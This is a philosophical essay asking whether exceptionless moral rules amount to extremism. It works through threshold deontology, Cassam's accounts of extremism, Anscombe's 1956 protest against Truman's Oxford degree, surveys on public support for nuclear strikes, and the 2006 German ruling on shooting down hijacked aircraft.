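# Strict moral rules and the charge of extremism

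## Strict rules, weighing, and what "extremist" can mean

Moral absolutism is the view that at least one kind of act is always wrong, however much good it would do. The usual candidates are killing innocent people, torturing them, and lying. An absolutist about torture will not torture an innocent person even to find a bomb that would kill a million others. Many people reject absolutism in favor of a graded framework, which is any ethical view that gives every moral consideration a finite weight, so that enough on the other side can always outweigh it.

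People who make moral decisions by weighing competing considerations often call those who refuse to do so "extremists" or "fanatics", since the refusal can look like a defect of mind. Opponents of slavery were called both in the nineteenth century. Russia has banned the Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse to bear arms, as extremists. Other people with equally strict rules, including some judges, have largely escaped the charge. Whether "extremist" describes a fault or only a disagreement depends on what the word means and what a strict rule is, and neither is as obvious as it seems.

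### Outcomes, constraints and duties that can give way

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of how good their outcomes are. A consequentialist first decides which outcomes are good, then judges each choice by how much of that good it produces. Utilitarians count only welfare. Others care about how evenly people share it, and a consequentialist can also count violations of rights as bad outcomes. But a consequentialist who wants as few violations as possible will still violate one person's rights to prevent two violations elsewhere.

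Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better outcome. The standard example is a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls Transplant. Five people in a hospital will die unless they get new organs, and a surgeon could rescue all five by cutting up a healthy patient. If nothing else is at stake, a consequentialist must tell the surgeon to kill the healthy patient. A deontologist says no, because the killing would violate a constraint, which is a moral limit on what one may do to bring about good results. Most deontologists also believe in options, which are permissions to do less good than one could. For example, a parent may save their own child instead of two strangers' children.

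A constraint against killing can forbid killing one person even to stop five killings, which is awkward if killing is so terrible. The usual reply is that each of us has a duty not to kill, which is different from a duty to minimize killings. Critics find this self-absorbed because it puts the agent's own moral record ahead of preventing harm. Some deontologists answer by basing the constraint on the victim's rights instead. On their account, the surgeon may not kill the healthy patient because the patient has a right not to be used as a mere means.

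Absolutism, in the sense used here, is one kind of deontology. Much of the confusion about "extreme" moral views comes from assuming that all deontologists are absolutists.

The standard example of a rule without exceptions is the ban on lying in Immanuel Kant's 1797 essay on a supposed right to lie. The French politician and writer Benjamin Constant had attributed to Kant the view that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where one's friend is hiding. Kant had never defended anything so strict in print, but he now did. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, points out that the householder can't escape by staying silent, because the murderer threatens to kill him too unless he answers yes or no. Kant's argument, which belongs to the philosophy of law, is that a right to lie would undermine the possibility of contracts and so wrong humanity in general.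 Timmermann, who spent nearly 25 years on the essay, thinks this argument is very poor. According to Varden's lexicon entry, *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, Kant also claimed that a well-meaning liar must answer in court for whatever follows from the lie, however unforeseeable, while someone who tells the murderer the truth is not legally accountable for the result.

W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, thought this far too simple. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) proposed that our basic duties are "prima facie", meaning that each is a real reason for an act but can be outweighed by a stronger duty. He listed duties to keep promises (which for him included an implicit promise not to lie), to repair past wrongs, to return services, to see that people get what they deserve, to do good to others, to improve oneself, and not to injure anyone. If I have promised to meet a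 friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, Ross says I should break the promise. He would also lie to the murderer in Kant's example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010).

Ross is still not a consequentialist. If keeping a promise and helping a stranger would produce exactly equal amounts of good, a consequentialist has no reason to prefer either, but Ross thinks one should plainly keep the promise. He also holds that the duty not to harm is more stringent than the duty to help, so a small net gain never justifies an injury. He gives no formula for weighing duties. One studies the situation until one forms a considered opinion about which duty is weightiest. Ross replies that his opponents have no formula either when they have to compare, say, a gain in knowledge with a gain in pleasure.

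Threshold deontology is closer to Kant's view. It holds that one must respect a constraint until doing so would lead to harm above some high threshold. A threshold deontologist might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but permit it to save a thousand. Some set the same threshold for every constraint, while others set a higher one for more serious wrongs, so that it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Critics ask why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred.

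### One life against n

Suppose that killing one innocent person would save *n* others, that every life counts the same, and that nothing else is at stake. Killing then leads to one death instead of *n*, a net gain of *n* − 1 lives.

At *n* = 1 the gain is zero, so a consequentialist has no reason to kill, and even the smallest bad side effect, such as the fear the killing would spread, makes it the worse option. From *n* = 2 the gain is positive, and a consequentialist permits the killing (strictly, requires it). A threshold deontologist with a threshold of 1,000 forbids it up to *n* = 999 and permits it from *n* = 1,000. An absolutist forbids it at every *n*.

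| Lives saved (*n*) | Consequentialist | Threshold deontologist | Absolutist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no case for killing | forbids | forbids |
| 2 to 999 | permits | forbids | forbids |
| 1,000 or more | permits | permits | forbids |

The three agree only at *n* = 1, which covers nearly every murder people consider. From 2 to 999, only the consequentialist permits killing, and from 1,000 up, only the absolutist forbids it. Their thresholds for permitting killing are therefore 2, 1,000 and infinity. Ross would refuse at *n* = 1, since he says we should not in general kill one person to keep another alive, but he would permit killing at some higher number that he does not specify.

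The threshold deontologist and the absolutist give the same verdict for every *n* from 1 to 999, and someone who watched them both through an ordinary lifetime could not tell them apart. But the threshold deontologist's constraint has a finite weight, so the view counts, just barely, as a graded framework. The charge of extremism applies to both if it is about refusing to kill one person to save 500. If the objection is to having no threshold at all, it applies only to the absolutist and concerns cases that hardly anybody meets.

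The example also leaves out the scope of the rule, which is separate from its strictness. A rule can be completely strict while covering very little. Philosophers who disagree about numbers also disagree about what counts as the forbidden act. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. Many deontologists allow this. On one account, the bystander foresees the one death without intending it, either as a goal or as a means. On another, the bystander only redirects a threat that already exists. Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the same trolley is different on both accounts, since his body is the means of rescue. An absolute ban on intentionally killing the innocent therefore leaves a person free to weigh the number of lives saved in many cases.

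The most recent PhilPapers survey, from late 2020, went to 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries or publishing in English, and 1,785 completed it. *Survey Results* reports that 32% accepted or leaned toward deontology, 31% toward consequentialism and 37% toward virtue ethics, which starts from what makes a good character instead of from rules or outcomes. Respondents could pick more than one view, and the figures fall to 20%, 21% and 25% if we count only those who picked one. No view comes near a majority, so if "extremist" only means that most experts disagree, the charge applies to all three.

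The footbridge question in the same survey is the *n*-lives example at *n* = 5, and 56% said not to push while 22% said to push. In the trolley case, 63% would switch and 13% would not. So a majority of these philosophers favour some constraint against killing, even when killing would save a net four lives. The survey had no question about saving a thousand or a million lives, so it doesn't show how many of the 56% are absolutists, though probably far fewer than all of them are.

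Two other views are easily confused with absolutism. One is moral objectivism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong that do not depend on custom or opinion. People often say "moral absolutes" when they mean this. But a consequentialist can believe that killing the one to save the two is objectively right in every culture. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deontology presupposes no particular theory of what moral truths are or how we know them. The survey supports this distinction, since 62% of respondents accepted or leaned toward moral realism, a close relative of objectivism, nearly twice the share that favoured deontology of any kind.

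The other is graded absolutism, a doctrine in Christian ethics that the theologian Norman Geisler defended. It ranks God's commands. When two of them conflict, a person must follow the higher one and does no wrong in setting aside the lower. Someone who lies to save a friend from a murderer has obeyed the command to protect life and needs no forgiveness for the lie. Because "do not lie" can give way to a higher command, it is not absolute in the sense that Kant's rule is, despite the doctrine's name. Only a command that nothing outranks could be absolute in that sense.

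### Four things the word can mean

The philosopher Quassim Cassam's *Extremism* (2022) gives a chapter each to extreme ideologies, extreme methods and the psychology of extremists. These correspond to three different accusations, and one can be true of a person without the others.

The simplest kind is ideological extremism, which means supporting an ideology at one end of a spectrum. The familiar spectrum runs from left to right, but Cassam (2024), in *What is extremism?*, allows for others, since the Islamic State, or ISIS, is hard to place on that one. ISIS is easy to place at the violent end of a scale that runs from complete pacifism to enthusiasm for violence. Fascism and communism are at opposite ends of the left-right scale but perhaps at the same end of a scale of authoritarianism. Taken literally, this definition implies that a person with a strict moral rule against ever using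 violence holds an extreme view by the same measure as ISIS, because complete pacifism is also an end of a scale.

Methods extremism is the use or endorsement of extreme means in pursuit of political goals. Violence is the obvious example, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Cassam (2022), in *Replies to Elizabeth Frazer and Daniel Gordon*, counts the hunger strike of Bobby Sands, the IRA prisoner who starved himself to death over 66 days, as an extreme method because so few people could bear it. Someone who uses necessary and proportionate violence in a just cause, however, need not be a methods extremist. Applying the label therefore requires judging the cause, which Cassam accepts because he regards "extremist" as an irreducibly evaluative and contested term.

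That leads to inconsistent verdicts, including Cassam's own. Cassam (2021), in *The Vices and Virtues of Extremism*, concludes that the African National Congress, which fought apartheid partly by bombing, was extremist in the methods sense. But Cassam (2021), in *Extremism is a state of mind*, says that armed struggle did not make the ANC's leaders methods extremists. One can perhaps reconcile the two by separating the organisation from its leaders. Still, if Cassam has trouble applying his own concept to such a well-known case, others will too.

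Psychological extremism, the sense Cassam develops most fully, is a mindset. He describes extremists of this kind as preoccupied with purity and with persecution, which is usually imaginary. They hate and fear outsiders, pity themselves, and are prone to conspiracy theories and visions of catastrophe or utopia. They detest compromise, have no doubts when they should, and are indifferent to how their policies affect people. Someone must have a reasonable number of these traits to count as an extremist in this sense, but no single trait is essential.

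Besides these three, Cassam describes a positional conception, which defines extremism as distance from the majority. He cites the American political philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an extreme position falls near the fringe of something like a normal distribution of opinion. Positional extremism overlaps with ideological extremism but is not quite the same. Total opposition to slavery is as far as one can go on the subject, yet nearly everyone holds that view today, while two centuries ago it was a fringe view in much of the world. Distance from the majority is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the majority is right.

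Other writers approach extremism differently. The philosopher Spencer Case treats it as a vice, and legislatures and courts have their own definitions, some of them very broad.

### Does the concept collapse?

In *Quassim Cassam, Extremism*, a review of Cassam's book, Frazer (2022) raises an objection to his scheme that matters for every later use of the word. Either "extreme" measures distance from the norm, in which case it is relative and not a criticism, or it refers to something substantive, in which case the real complaint is about something else. If a group burns its prisoners alive or terrorises a town, the complaint is about cruelty or terror. The word "extremism" adds nothing to either charge, and people who see extremists everywhere may be seeing them as earlier generations saw witches.

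Frazer has some sympathy with this. She suspects that fanatics, fundamentalists, terrorists and radicals overlap as games do in Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion, with no single feature common to all of them. One can draw a boundary around some of the cases for a purpose. She considers it a political question whether to draw one around "extremists", when police and courts already act on that label against people who have broken no law.

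Cassam replies that a blurred concept is still a concept. He argues that debunking one requires showing that it is useless for describing and explaining the world, like the concept of a mermaid. He thinks the concept of extremism is useful, because without it we could not describe ideologies that take a political idea to its limit, or explain why groups with opposite doctrines are so similar in temper and habits of thought. He also thinks a clear boundary between extremism and terrorism helps to restrain the police. British counter-terrorism policy conflates the two, and the remedy is to insist that they differ.

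This is a good answer to the charge that the word is empty, but a weaker one to the second half of the dilemma. The extremist mindset is a combination of hatred, dogmatism, self-pity and callousness, and one can condemn each of those without the word. Cassam can fairly claim that the combination is worth naming because, as an empirical matter, these traits keep turning up together, in Anders Breivik (the far-right murderer of 77 people in Norway) as well as in ISIS and the Khmer Rouge. Calling someone an extremist in this sense means claiming that they have a fair part of the combination, and a single refusal to compromise is not enough to show that.

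However, Cassam builds his account of the extremist mindset from people and groups that almost everyone already calls extremist, and he concedes that all of his main examples are violent. A mindset modelled on mass killers will not much resemble a Quaker's. If his account classes strict but harmless people as non-extremists, that is partly because of the examples he chose.

### Is strictness a sign of extremism?

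Strict moralists do resemble Cassam's extremist in two ways. They refuse to compromise on the rule, and they will not let bad consequences change their verdict.

Cassam counts a rigid refusal to compromise on principles as one element of the extremist mindset, but far from enough to make someone an extremist. It would be perverse, he says, to call uncompromising liberals extremists if they do not hate their opponents, have no obsession with purity or victimhood, and care what happens to people. Certainty is not a symptom in itself either, since someone can be certain that slavery is indefensible and be perfectly sane.

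It is harder to distinguish the absolutist from the fanatic when it comes to consequences. Cassam describes the fanatic as someone who regards unfortunate repercussions as worth accepting, and an absolutist who lets a million people die rather than kill one seems to fit. The best reply is that absolutists can care about an outcome without letting it decide what they do. They can grieve for the million and do everything short of the forbidden act to save them. The Khmer Rouge, according to Cassam, did not even regret the deaths they caused. They were also sacrificing people to a goal, which an absolute ban on killing the innocent rules out. Cassam's motto for the extremist, about breaking eggs to make an omelette, fits people who weigh harms against benefits and do it badly. Even so, the reply will not satisfy everyone, because the million still die however much the absolutist grieves.

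The question for actual cases is whether having a rule with no exceptions is itself a sign of extremism in any of these senses. For each person or group, one can ask what the rule forbade, what was lost by keeping it, and who bore the loss. Then one can check the senses separately: whether the view stood at the end of some spectrum or was merely far from what the neighbours thought, what means its holders used, and whether they showed the hatred, obsession with purity and indifference to suffering that Cassam describes. It also helps to imagine the same people with a rule that gives way only above a very high threshold. If everything their critics objected to would still be there, the critics were not objecting to strictness.

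A few cases cannot establish how often strictness and extremism go together, but they can refute the claim that one guarantees the other. A single person with an exceptionless rule and none of the marks of extremism would disprove it, and an extremist who weighed everything would show that weighing does not always prevent extremism.

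## Anscombe's protest against a degree for Truman

In 1956 Oxford University proposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman, who as US president had ordered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. On 1 May the proposal came before the assembly of the university's academics, and Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher at Somerville College, spoke against it. She said that Truman was guilty of mass murder. Wiseman recounts in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention* that Anscombe saw no difference in principle between honouring him and honouring Nero or Genghis Khan.

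She lost overwhelmingly, though accounts differ on how many people supported her. Reporters from the Times and the Manchester Guardian heard nobody call out against the degree, but a man who was present wrote to the Guardian that some had. The Tablet's *How Elizabeth Anscombe's protest changed the course of moral philosophy* gives the number of her supporters as three. According to a 1985 article in The New York Review of Books, there were very few and nobody recorded the number. Anscombe wrote that someone had told the dons of St John's College that the women were up to something and that the dons must go and vote them down.

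The same assembly sometimes refused to give politicians degrees. In 1975 it rejected Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of Pakistan by 239 votes to 181, because opponents thought he had a part in the massacres in Bangladesh, and in 1985 it rejected Margaret Thatcher by 738 to 319 over cuts to education. But Truman received his degree on 20 June 1956, when the university's orator praised him as "a man of courage and energy", according to Press' *Honorary Degree For Mr Truman* (1956). Asked about Anscombe, Truman said he had decided on the facts as they stood at the time and would do it again.

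### What made the bombing murder

The main premise of Anscombe's pamphlet "Mr Truman's Degree" is that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder. She also held that murder is never permissible, whatever it would achieve. The Allies had threatened Japan with "prompt and utter destruction" unless it surrendered unconditionally, and the bombs carried out the threat. By Wiseman's figures, they killed between 75,000 and 125,000 people at once and about as many again by the end of the year. Anscombe concluded that Truman was a murderer, because those deaths were the means of forcing a surrender.

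Stuchlik (2024) explains in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* that Anscombe contrasts the innocent with the *nocentes*, Latin for those who are doing harm, so "innocent" does not mean morally good. In war, people stop being innocent when they take part in something objectively unjust, such as an unjust attack. A reluctant conscript in an aggressor's army is therefore a legitimate target, but a civilian who cheers him on is not. In the pamphlet, Anscombe also counts people who supply the fighters with the means of fighting as legitimate targets, but not a farmer whose wheat the troops may eat.

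Anscombe thought pacifism false and harmful. In "War and Murder" (1961), she argued that people who learn to regard all killing as wicked see no reason to set limits once they go to war. She also applied her rule to her own country. In 1940 she and Norman Daniel published a pamphlet criticising the British government for threatening to bomb German civilians if Germany bombed civilians first.

The obvious defence of Truman is that the bombs saved lives. The Allies had recently invaded the Japanese island of Okinawa, where 90,000 soldiers and 150,000 civilians died, and Truman feared a repetition across all of Japan. In her pamphlet, Anscombe concedes that, given the conditions, the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives, since an invasion would have killed many soldiers on both sides and many civilians. But she blames the Allies for those conditions, because they had insisted on unconditional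 surrender and disregarded Japan's wish to negotiate. In a letter the following year, she more bluntly called the claim that Truman saved lives a known lie, because he knew the Japanese were seeking to surrender on terms.

Historians still dispute what terms Tokyo would have accepted. Whatever the answer, this part of Anscombe's argument doesn't depend on absolutism. A consequentialist can also argue that the bombs should be compared with a negotiated peace instead of an invasion.

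Anscombe's other answer depends on a strict rule against killing the innocent. She thought that even if the only alternative had been an invasion, the killing would still have been murder, despite the lives it saved. She imagines an opponent asking whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people, or a million if a thousand is not enough, and treats the question with contempt.

### Intended and foreseen deaths

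An air force that attacks munitions factories and dockyards will certainly kill some innocent people, however careful it is. Anscombe says this is not necessarily murder, but that it is murder if the air force is unscrupulous about it. If her rule covered every civilian death, it would forbid almost any modern war.

Anscombe is relying on the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. It holds that one may never intend an evil such as an innocent person's death, as a goal or as a means. But one may sometimes do something that one foresees will cause such a death, if the good at stake is important enough. Anscombe's own version, which she called the "principle of side effects", is more modest. It holds only that the ban on murder does not cover every unintended death. An unintended killing can still be murder. Stuchlik's example is a man who burns down a house for the insurance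 money without caring whether anyone is inside. But it is not murder when a driver rushing a bomb out of town swerves to shake off a policeman who has jumped onto the car, knowing that the fall may kill him.

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Anscombe argues that without the distinction between what people intend and what they only foresee, they would have no firm ground for refusing any act. She describes a man who supports a child and must either do something disgraceful or go to prison and leave the child without support. If he is as responsible for what he foresees as for what he intends, he has to compare the two evils and may well conclude that he should do the disgraceful thing. Anscombe replies that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions but not for those of their good actions. Kant said something very similar about the householder who tells a murderer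 the truth.

The main difficulty is saying what a person intends. The philosopher Patrick Nowell-Smith raised it in a 1957 letter to the BBC's magazine, The Listener. He asked whether Truman's act was signing an order, killing a number of Japanese, or saving a number of lives. If it was only the signing, there is nothing to condemn. If its effects are part of the act, the lives saved should count as well as the deaths.

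Anscombe admitted that this was a "colossal difficulty". She was lecturing on it that term, and the lectures became her book *Intention*. Her method is to keep asking "Why?" In the book's main example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, and he works the pump to send poisoned water into a house and kill the people who live there. The pump may also be clicking out a rhythm, but that does not help to explain why he is working it, so he does not make the rhythm intentionally.

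The same method suggests a reply to Nowell-Smith. Truman signed the order to have the bombs dropped, had them dropped to kill and destroy, and did that to end the war without an invasion. He intended both the killing and the saving of lives. But for Anscombe, one intended murder is enough to make the act wrong, whatever good comes after it.

That works only if the killing is on the list, and a determined opponent can deny that it is. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a bomber who wants to terrify an enemy into surrender needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they then got up unharmed, the plan would have worked just as well. Almost everyone finds this absurd, because blowing people up is too close to killing them for anyone to intend one without the other. However, philosophers have not agreed on how close two things must be for this to hold.

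The distinction between means and side effects can also seem not to matter, even when it is clear. Anscombe discusses a group of people trapped in a flooding cave because a man is stuck in the only exit. They can blow him up with dynamite, or they can open another exit by moving a rock that will roll down and crush his head. His death is a means in the first case and a side effect in the second, but he dies either way, and she expects many philosophers to scorn the difference. She replies that people who would move the rock but refuse the dynamite at least show that they reject any policy of using innocent deaths as a means. She also suggests that moving the rock is murder too if his death is certain. Stuchlik objects that this would seem to condemn bombing a military target with civilians nearby, which the doctrine has traditionally allowed.

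### "A corrupt mind"

In February 1957 Anscombe gave a BBC radio talk on whether Oxford moral philosophy corrupted the young. She said it did not, because it only taught them what the country already believed. The Listener printed fifteen letters about the talk over seven weeks, four of them hers. R. M. Hare, whom she had singled out, accused her of disapproving of the desire to prevent suffering. Antony Flew complained of "bitter sneers" and Nowell-Smith of sarcasm and misrepresentation. The exchange was mostly about her manners and fairness and hardly addressed whether a moral rule can be without exceptions. Anscombe replied that her colleagues were angry because she had described them truthfully.

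In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, published the next year, Anscombe coined the word "consequentialism" and used it more broadly than philosophers do now. She applied it even to Ross, on the ground that he thought the national interest could outweigh the wrong of getting an innocent person condemned. She was attacking every graded framework. She wrote "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind" about anyone who thinks, in advance, that whether to procure the execution of an innocent person might be an open question.

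Critics usually accuse absolutists of extremism, but here Anscombe, an absolutist, treats the willingness to weigh executing an innocent person as a defect of mind. She softens this a little in a footnote, where she says that someone who considers the execution when actually faced with the choice is "merely a normally tempted human being". Her complaint is about people who keep the option open in a seminar, where they don't face the choice. She thought that philosophers who discuss improbable emergencies get their students used to approving of similar acts when there is no emergency. She gives no evidence for this psychological claim.

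When Anscombe read the paper to an audience, someone asked about a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She doubted that giving in to people who made such a demand would prevent the war. She also objected to the assumption that the government had only two choices, since it might pretend to comply and arrange for the man to escape. This is sensible advice for real governments, but it doesn't answer the question, because the questioner can add that the escape would fail.

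Critics have objected to the remark. Forma de Vida's *Two Cases of Moral Corruption* warns that refusing to engage with people whose beliefs differ radically from ours can quickly lead to dogmatism, and notes that Anscombe constantly argued against views she found corrupting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the remark to impatience with the question, but also reads her as saying that a truly moral person would never even think of such a case, which is hard to reconcile with the footnote. Elsewhere in her paper, Anscombe is less dogmatic and says it must be good for anyone to suspect that they may be "hopelessly wrong in some essential way".

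The remark is still unfair. A threshold deontologist may be someone who would refuse to execute an innocent person in every situation likely to arise, and the remark condemns even that person merely for admitting that there could be an exception.

### Emergencies and thresholds

Thomas Nagel's "War and Massacre", published in 1972 during the Vietnam War, largely agrees with Anscombe. Nagel thinks hostility has to be directed at the person who provokes it, and at what that person is doing. One may shoot a soldier who is shooting, but killing his family to make him stop uses them as a means of putting pressure on him. Nagel is also wary of applying double effect too easily. If an army destroys a village of a hundred people because twenty of them are guerrillas, he asks whether the attack on all hundred isn't simply its means of killing the twenty.

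But Nagel accepts that the harm from keeping an absolute rule may become so great and so certain that a person finds the rule impossible to keep. He suggests that this person may have no honourable course and may do wrong whatever they choose, even by breaking the rule. This view departs only partly from absolutism, since it keeps the rule's full force but drops the assumption that one can always avoid doing wrong.

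Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) allows an exception for what he calls, borrowing a phrase from Winston Churchill, a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and much worse than an ordinary defeat. Walzer thinks Britain may have met both conditions, and so may have been justified in bombing German cities, when it stood alone against Nazi Germany and could hit back only with bombers. By the middle of 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and that excuse no longer applied, yet most of the bombing was still to come.

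Walzer allows exceptions to the rule in a true emergency, but Hiroshima does not qualify, because Japan was losing and the Allies could have offered it terms. He therefore agrees with Anscombe about Truman, partly for the same reason. He also thinks that leaders who break the rule in a true emergency are still guilty of a wrong. He notes that after the war Britain gave its other top commanders seats in the House of Lords but not Arthur Harris, who had run the bombing campaign. If it is right to withhold honors in such cases, someone could believe that the bombing of Hiroshima was necessary and still vote against the degree.

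Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, defends threshold deontology in *Placing Blame* (1997). He says that past the threshold, consequences determine what is right, and on his view, unlike Nagel's, there is always a right course of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes threshold deontology as an attempt to save deontology from the charge of fanaticism. Rawling points out in *Deontology* that the threshold deontologist's reason not to kill an innocent person is finite but stronger than the value of one life would make it.

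### Just below and just above the threshold

Larry Alexander, Moore's co-author on the Stanford entry, is a leading critic of the view. In "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000), he argues that any particular threshold is arbitrary and produces odd results on both sides.

Suppose a threshold deontologist forbids killing an innocent person unless it would save at least 1,000 lives. If 999 people are trapped in a building, and killing one innocent outsider would save them all, the deontologist has to let them die. But if somebody drags a passer-by into the building, 1,000 people are in danger and killing the outsider becomes permissible. Everyone in the building then survives, including the passer-by. One person is dead and the original 999 are alive, which is the same result the constraint ruled out before the passer-by was dragged in.

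If "the consequences decide" means that ordinary consequentialism takes over above the threshold, then one may kill 999 people to save 1,000, for a net gain of one life, even though below the threshold it was wrong to kill one person to save 999, for a net gain of 998.

A defender can fix this second problem by requiring a thousand lives for every killing. Killing *k* people is then permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 × *k*, so killing two requires saving 2,000 and killing 999 requires saving 999,000. But a consequentialist who counted each person they killed as a thousand deaths would reach the same verdicts, so critics say that threshold deontology has collapsed into a kind of consequentialism. The defender seems to have the stronger argument, because this would be a strange kind of consequentialism. Consequentialists generally hold that a death is equally bad whoever causes it,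 and they accuse deontologists of giving extra weight to their own killings.

Moore answers the charge that the threshold is arbitrary by pointing out that heaps exist, even though nobody can say how many stones make one. In the same way, we can know that a constraint gives way somewhere without knowing exactly where. Absolutists can't consistently object to vagueness as such, because Anscombe's concept of murder is also vague at its edges. Its clear centre is the intentional killing of the innocent, but she too has to weigh risks against benefits to decide whether an unintended killing counts as murder.

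However, a vague threshold does not solve the problem of the passer-by. Suppose killing the outsider is clearly wrong with 900 people in danger, clearly permissible with 1,100, and unclear in between. Then an agent could make the killing clearly permissible by endangering 200 passers-by at once. A better reply is that people whom the agent endangers for this purpose do not count towards the threshold. This solves the problem but does not explain why the threshold should be around a thousand lives instead of around a million. To justify the figure, threshold deontologists can offer little except considered judgment, which is also all Ross offered for weighing duties.

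### What the American public would accept

Anscombe had said that Oxford's philosophers only reflected the society around them. Much later, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested whether ordinary Americans accept a rule against killing civilians by asking them to imagine a war with Iran that recreated Truman's choice. According to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, the imagined war began with an Iranian attack on an American aircraft carrier that killed 2,403 sailors, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States could invade and march on Tehran, with 20,000 American soldiers predicted to die, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city.

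The experiment varied the type of bombing and the number of civilians it would kill. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* gives the share of people who preferred the bombing to the invasion:

| Attack on the city | Civilians killed | Preferred it to invading |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2,000,000 | 48% |

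More people would approve of a nuclear attack ordered by the president than preferred one themselves. About 60% would approve whether the attack killed 100,000 civilians or two million. Sagan concluded that public support for sparing civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war" (Stanford News, 2017).

So most respondents rejected Anscombe's rule, but they were not weighing lives as a consequentialist would. If every life counts equally, killing two million people to save 20,000 makes sense only if one assumes that the invasion would also have killed about two million Iranians. A twentyfold increase in deaths also made no real difference to approval. According to *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford, the prospect of more civilian deaths seemed to make people look for justifications in retribution and in the victims'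 complicity. "Kill the cockroaches" was one of the written explanations quoted in War on the Rocks.

Later work gives some reason for caution. Researchers who repeated the experiment argued in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Americans are shockingly willing to kill civilians nope* (2019) that the original wording had pushed people towards the bombing. When they controlled for this, only a minority preferred to target civilians. Of that minority, 12% gave reasons like "they deserve it", falling to 6% when people could answer in their own words instead of choosing between two terrible options.

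Sagan and Valentino also ran a survey in which 750 American adults read about a war between two imaginary countries, Eastland and Westria. According to Stanford News (2019), they concluded that Americans give moral license to whichever side they think is fighting for a just cause. Commenting on the results in *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War*, McMahan points out that one respondent in eight thought a country justified in fighting a war of unprovoked aggression. The share rose to one in seven if its soldiers also massacred women and children. In a follow-up survey, almost three quarters agreed that ethics doesn't apply in war, yet their answers to other questions imply that a sizeable share of the public are pacifists. McMahan's explanation is that many people are deeply confused about the subject. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single percentage,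 including the 60%.

If "extreme" means far from what most people think, Anscombe's rule probably is extreme, at least when the alternative is losing one's own soldiers. But while about 85% of Americans approved of Truman's decision in 1945, fewer than half do now, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2016). Anscombe's once-fringe verdict on the bombing is now mainstream, although many people who share it would not accept her rule.

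The answer changes if "extreme" means at one end of a spectrum. McMahan places pacifism at one end of the range of views about war, and the belief that ethics doesn't apply to war at the other. Anscombe, who accepted just wars and some civilian deaths, is in between, while nearly three quarters of the respondents in that follow-up survey put themselves at one end. Her methods were a speech, a pamphlet and some rude letters. The most worrying sign of extremism in Cassam's psychological sense is her refusal to argue with people whose minds she thought corrupt, but hatred of outsiders is easier to find in the remark about cockroaches.

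Very little of the quarrel at Oxford depended on Anscombe's rule having no exceptions. If she had allowed exceptions above a threshold as high as Walzer's, she could still have opposed the degree, and her colleagues could still have complained about the sneers. Her strictness matters in the case of the hydrogen bomb war. If there really were no third choice, she would have the government refuse to execute one innocent man, even though millions of other people would die as a result.

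## The German court ruling on shooting down hijacked planes

On 15 February 2006, fifty years after Anscombe's protest at Oxford, Germany's highest court ruled that parliament may not authorise the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent people on board, however many people on the ground this would save. The rule was about as strict as Anscombe's. Hardly anyone at Oxford had voted with her, but this rule came from eight judges in the legal establishment, and the government had to obey it.

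The law the court struck down was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the United States and a much less serious hijacking in January 2003. In the second case, an armed man took over a small aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. He was allowed to make the call and landed without resisting arrest.

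Two years later, section 14(3) of the new Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to fire on an aircraft if someone was going to use it to destroy human lives and there was no other way to stop it. Fighter pilots first had to try warning the plane, rerouting it, forcing it to land and firing warning shots. Only the defence minister or a deputy could give the final order. Six people filed a complaint with the court, saying that they flew often and that the Act allowed the state to kill them for being victims of a crime.

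### Why the state may not shoot

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* gives two grounds for voiding the provision. The first is that it violated the constitution's limits on federal power in a disaster. The federal government may send soldiers to help but may not use military weapons, and if the disaster affects several states, the whole cabinet, not one minister, must decide. This alone was enough to void the provision, but parliament could in principle have removed the problem by amending the constitution. That option was not available for the second ground, human dignity, because the constitution forbids amending its guarantee of dignity.

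The right to life is not absolute in German law, since parliament can limit it by statute. Dignity is the highest constitutional value, and the state violates it by treating a person as a "mere object". The passengers on a hijacked plane are helpless, and the hijackers are already treating them as objects. The court held that the state also treats them as objects if it shoots down the plane, because it kills them as a means to save others and decides on its own whether they will live.

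The court's claim that shooting down the plane uses the passengers as a means is open to doubt. By Anscombe's test, their deaths look more like a side effect, since shooting down the plane would save the people below just as well if the cabin were empty. The court's objection that the state disposes of people who can do nothing to avoid it is stronger, and it holds whether or not the passengers are used as a means.

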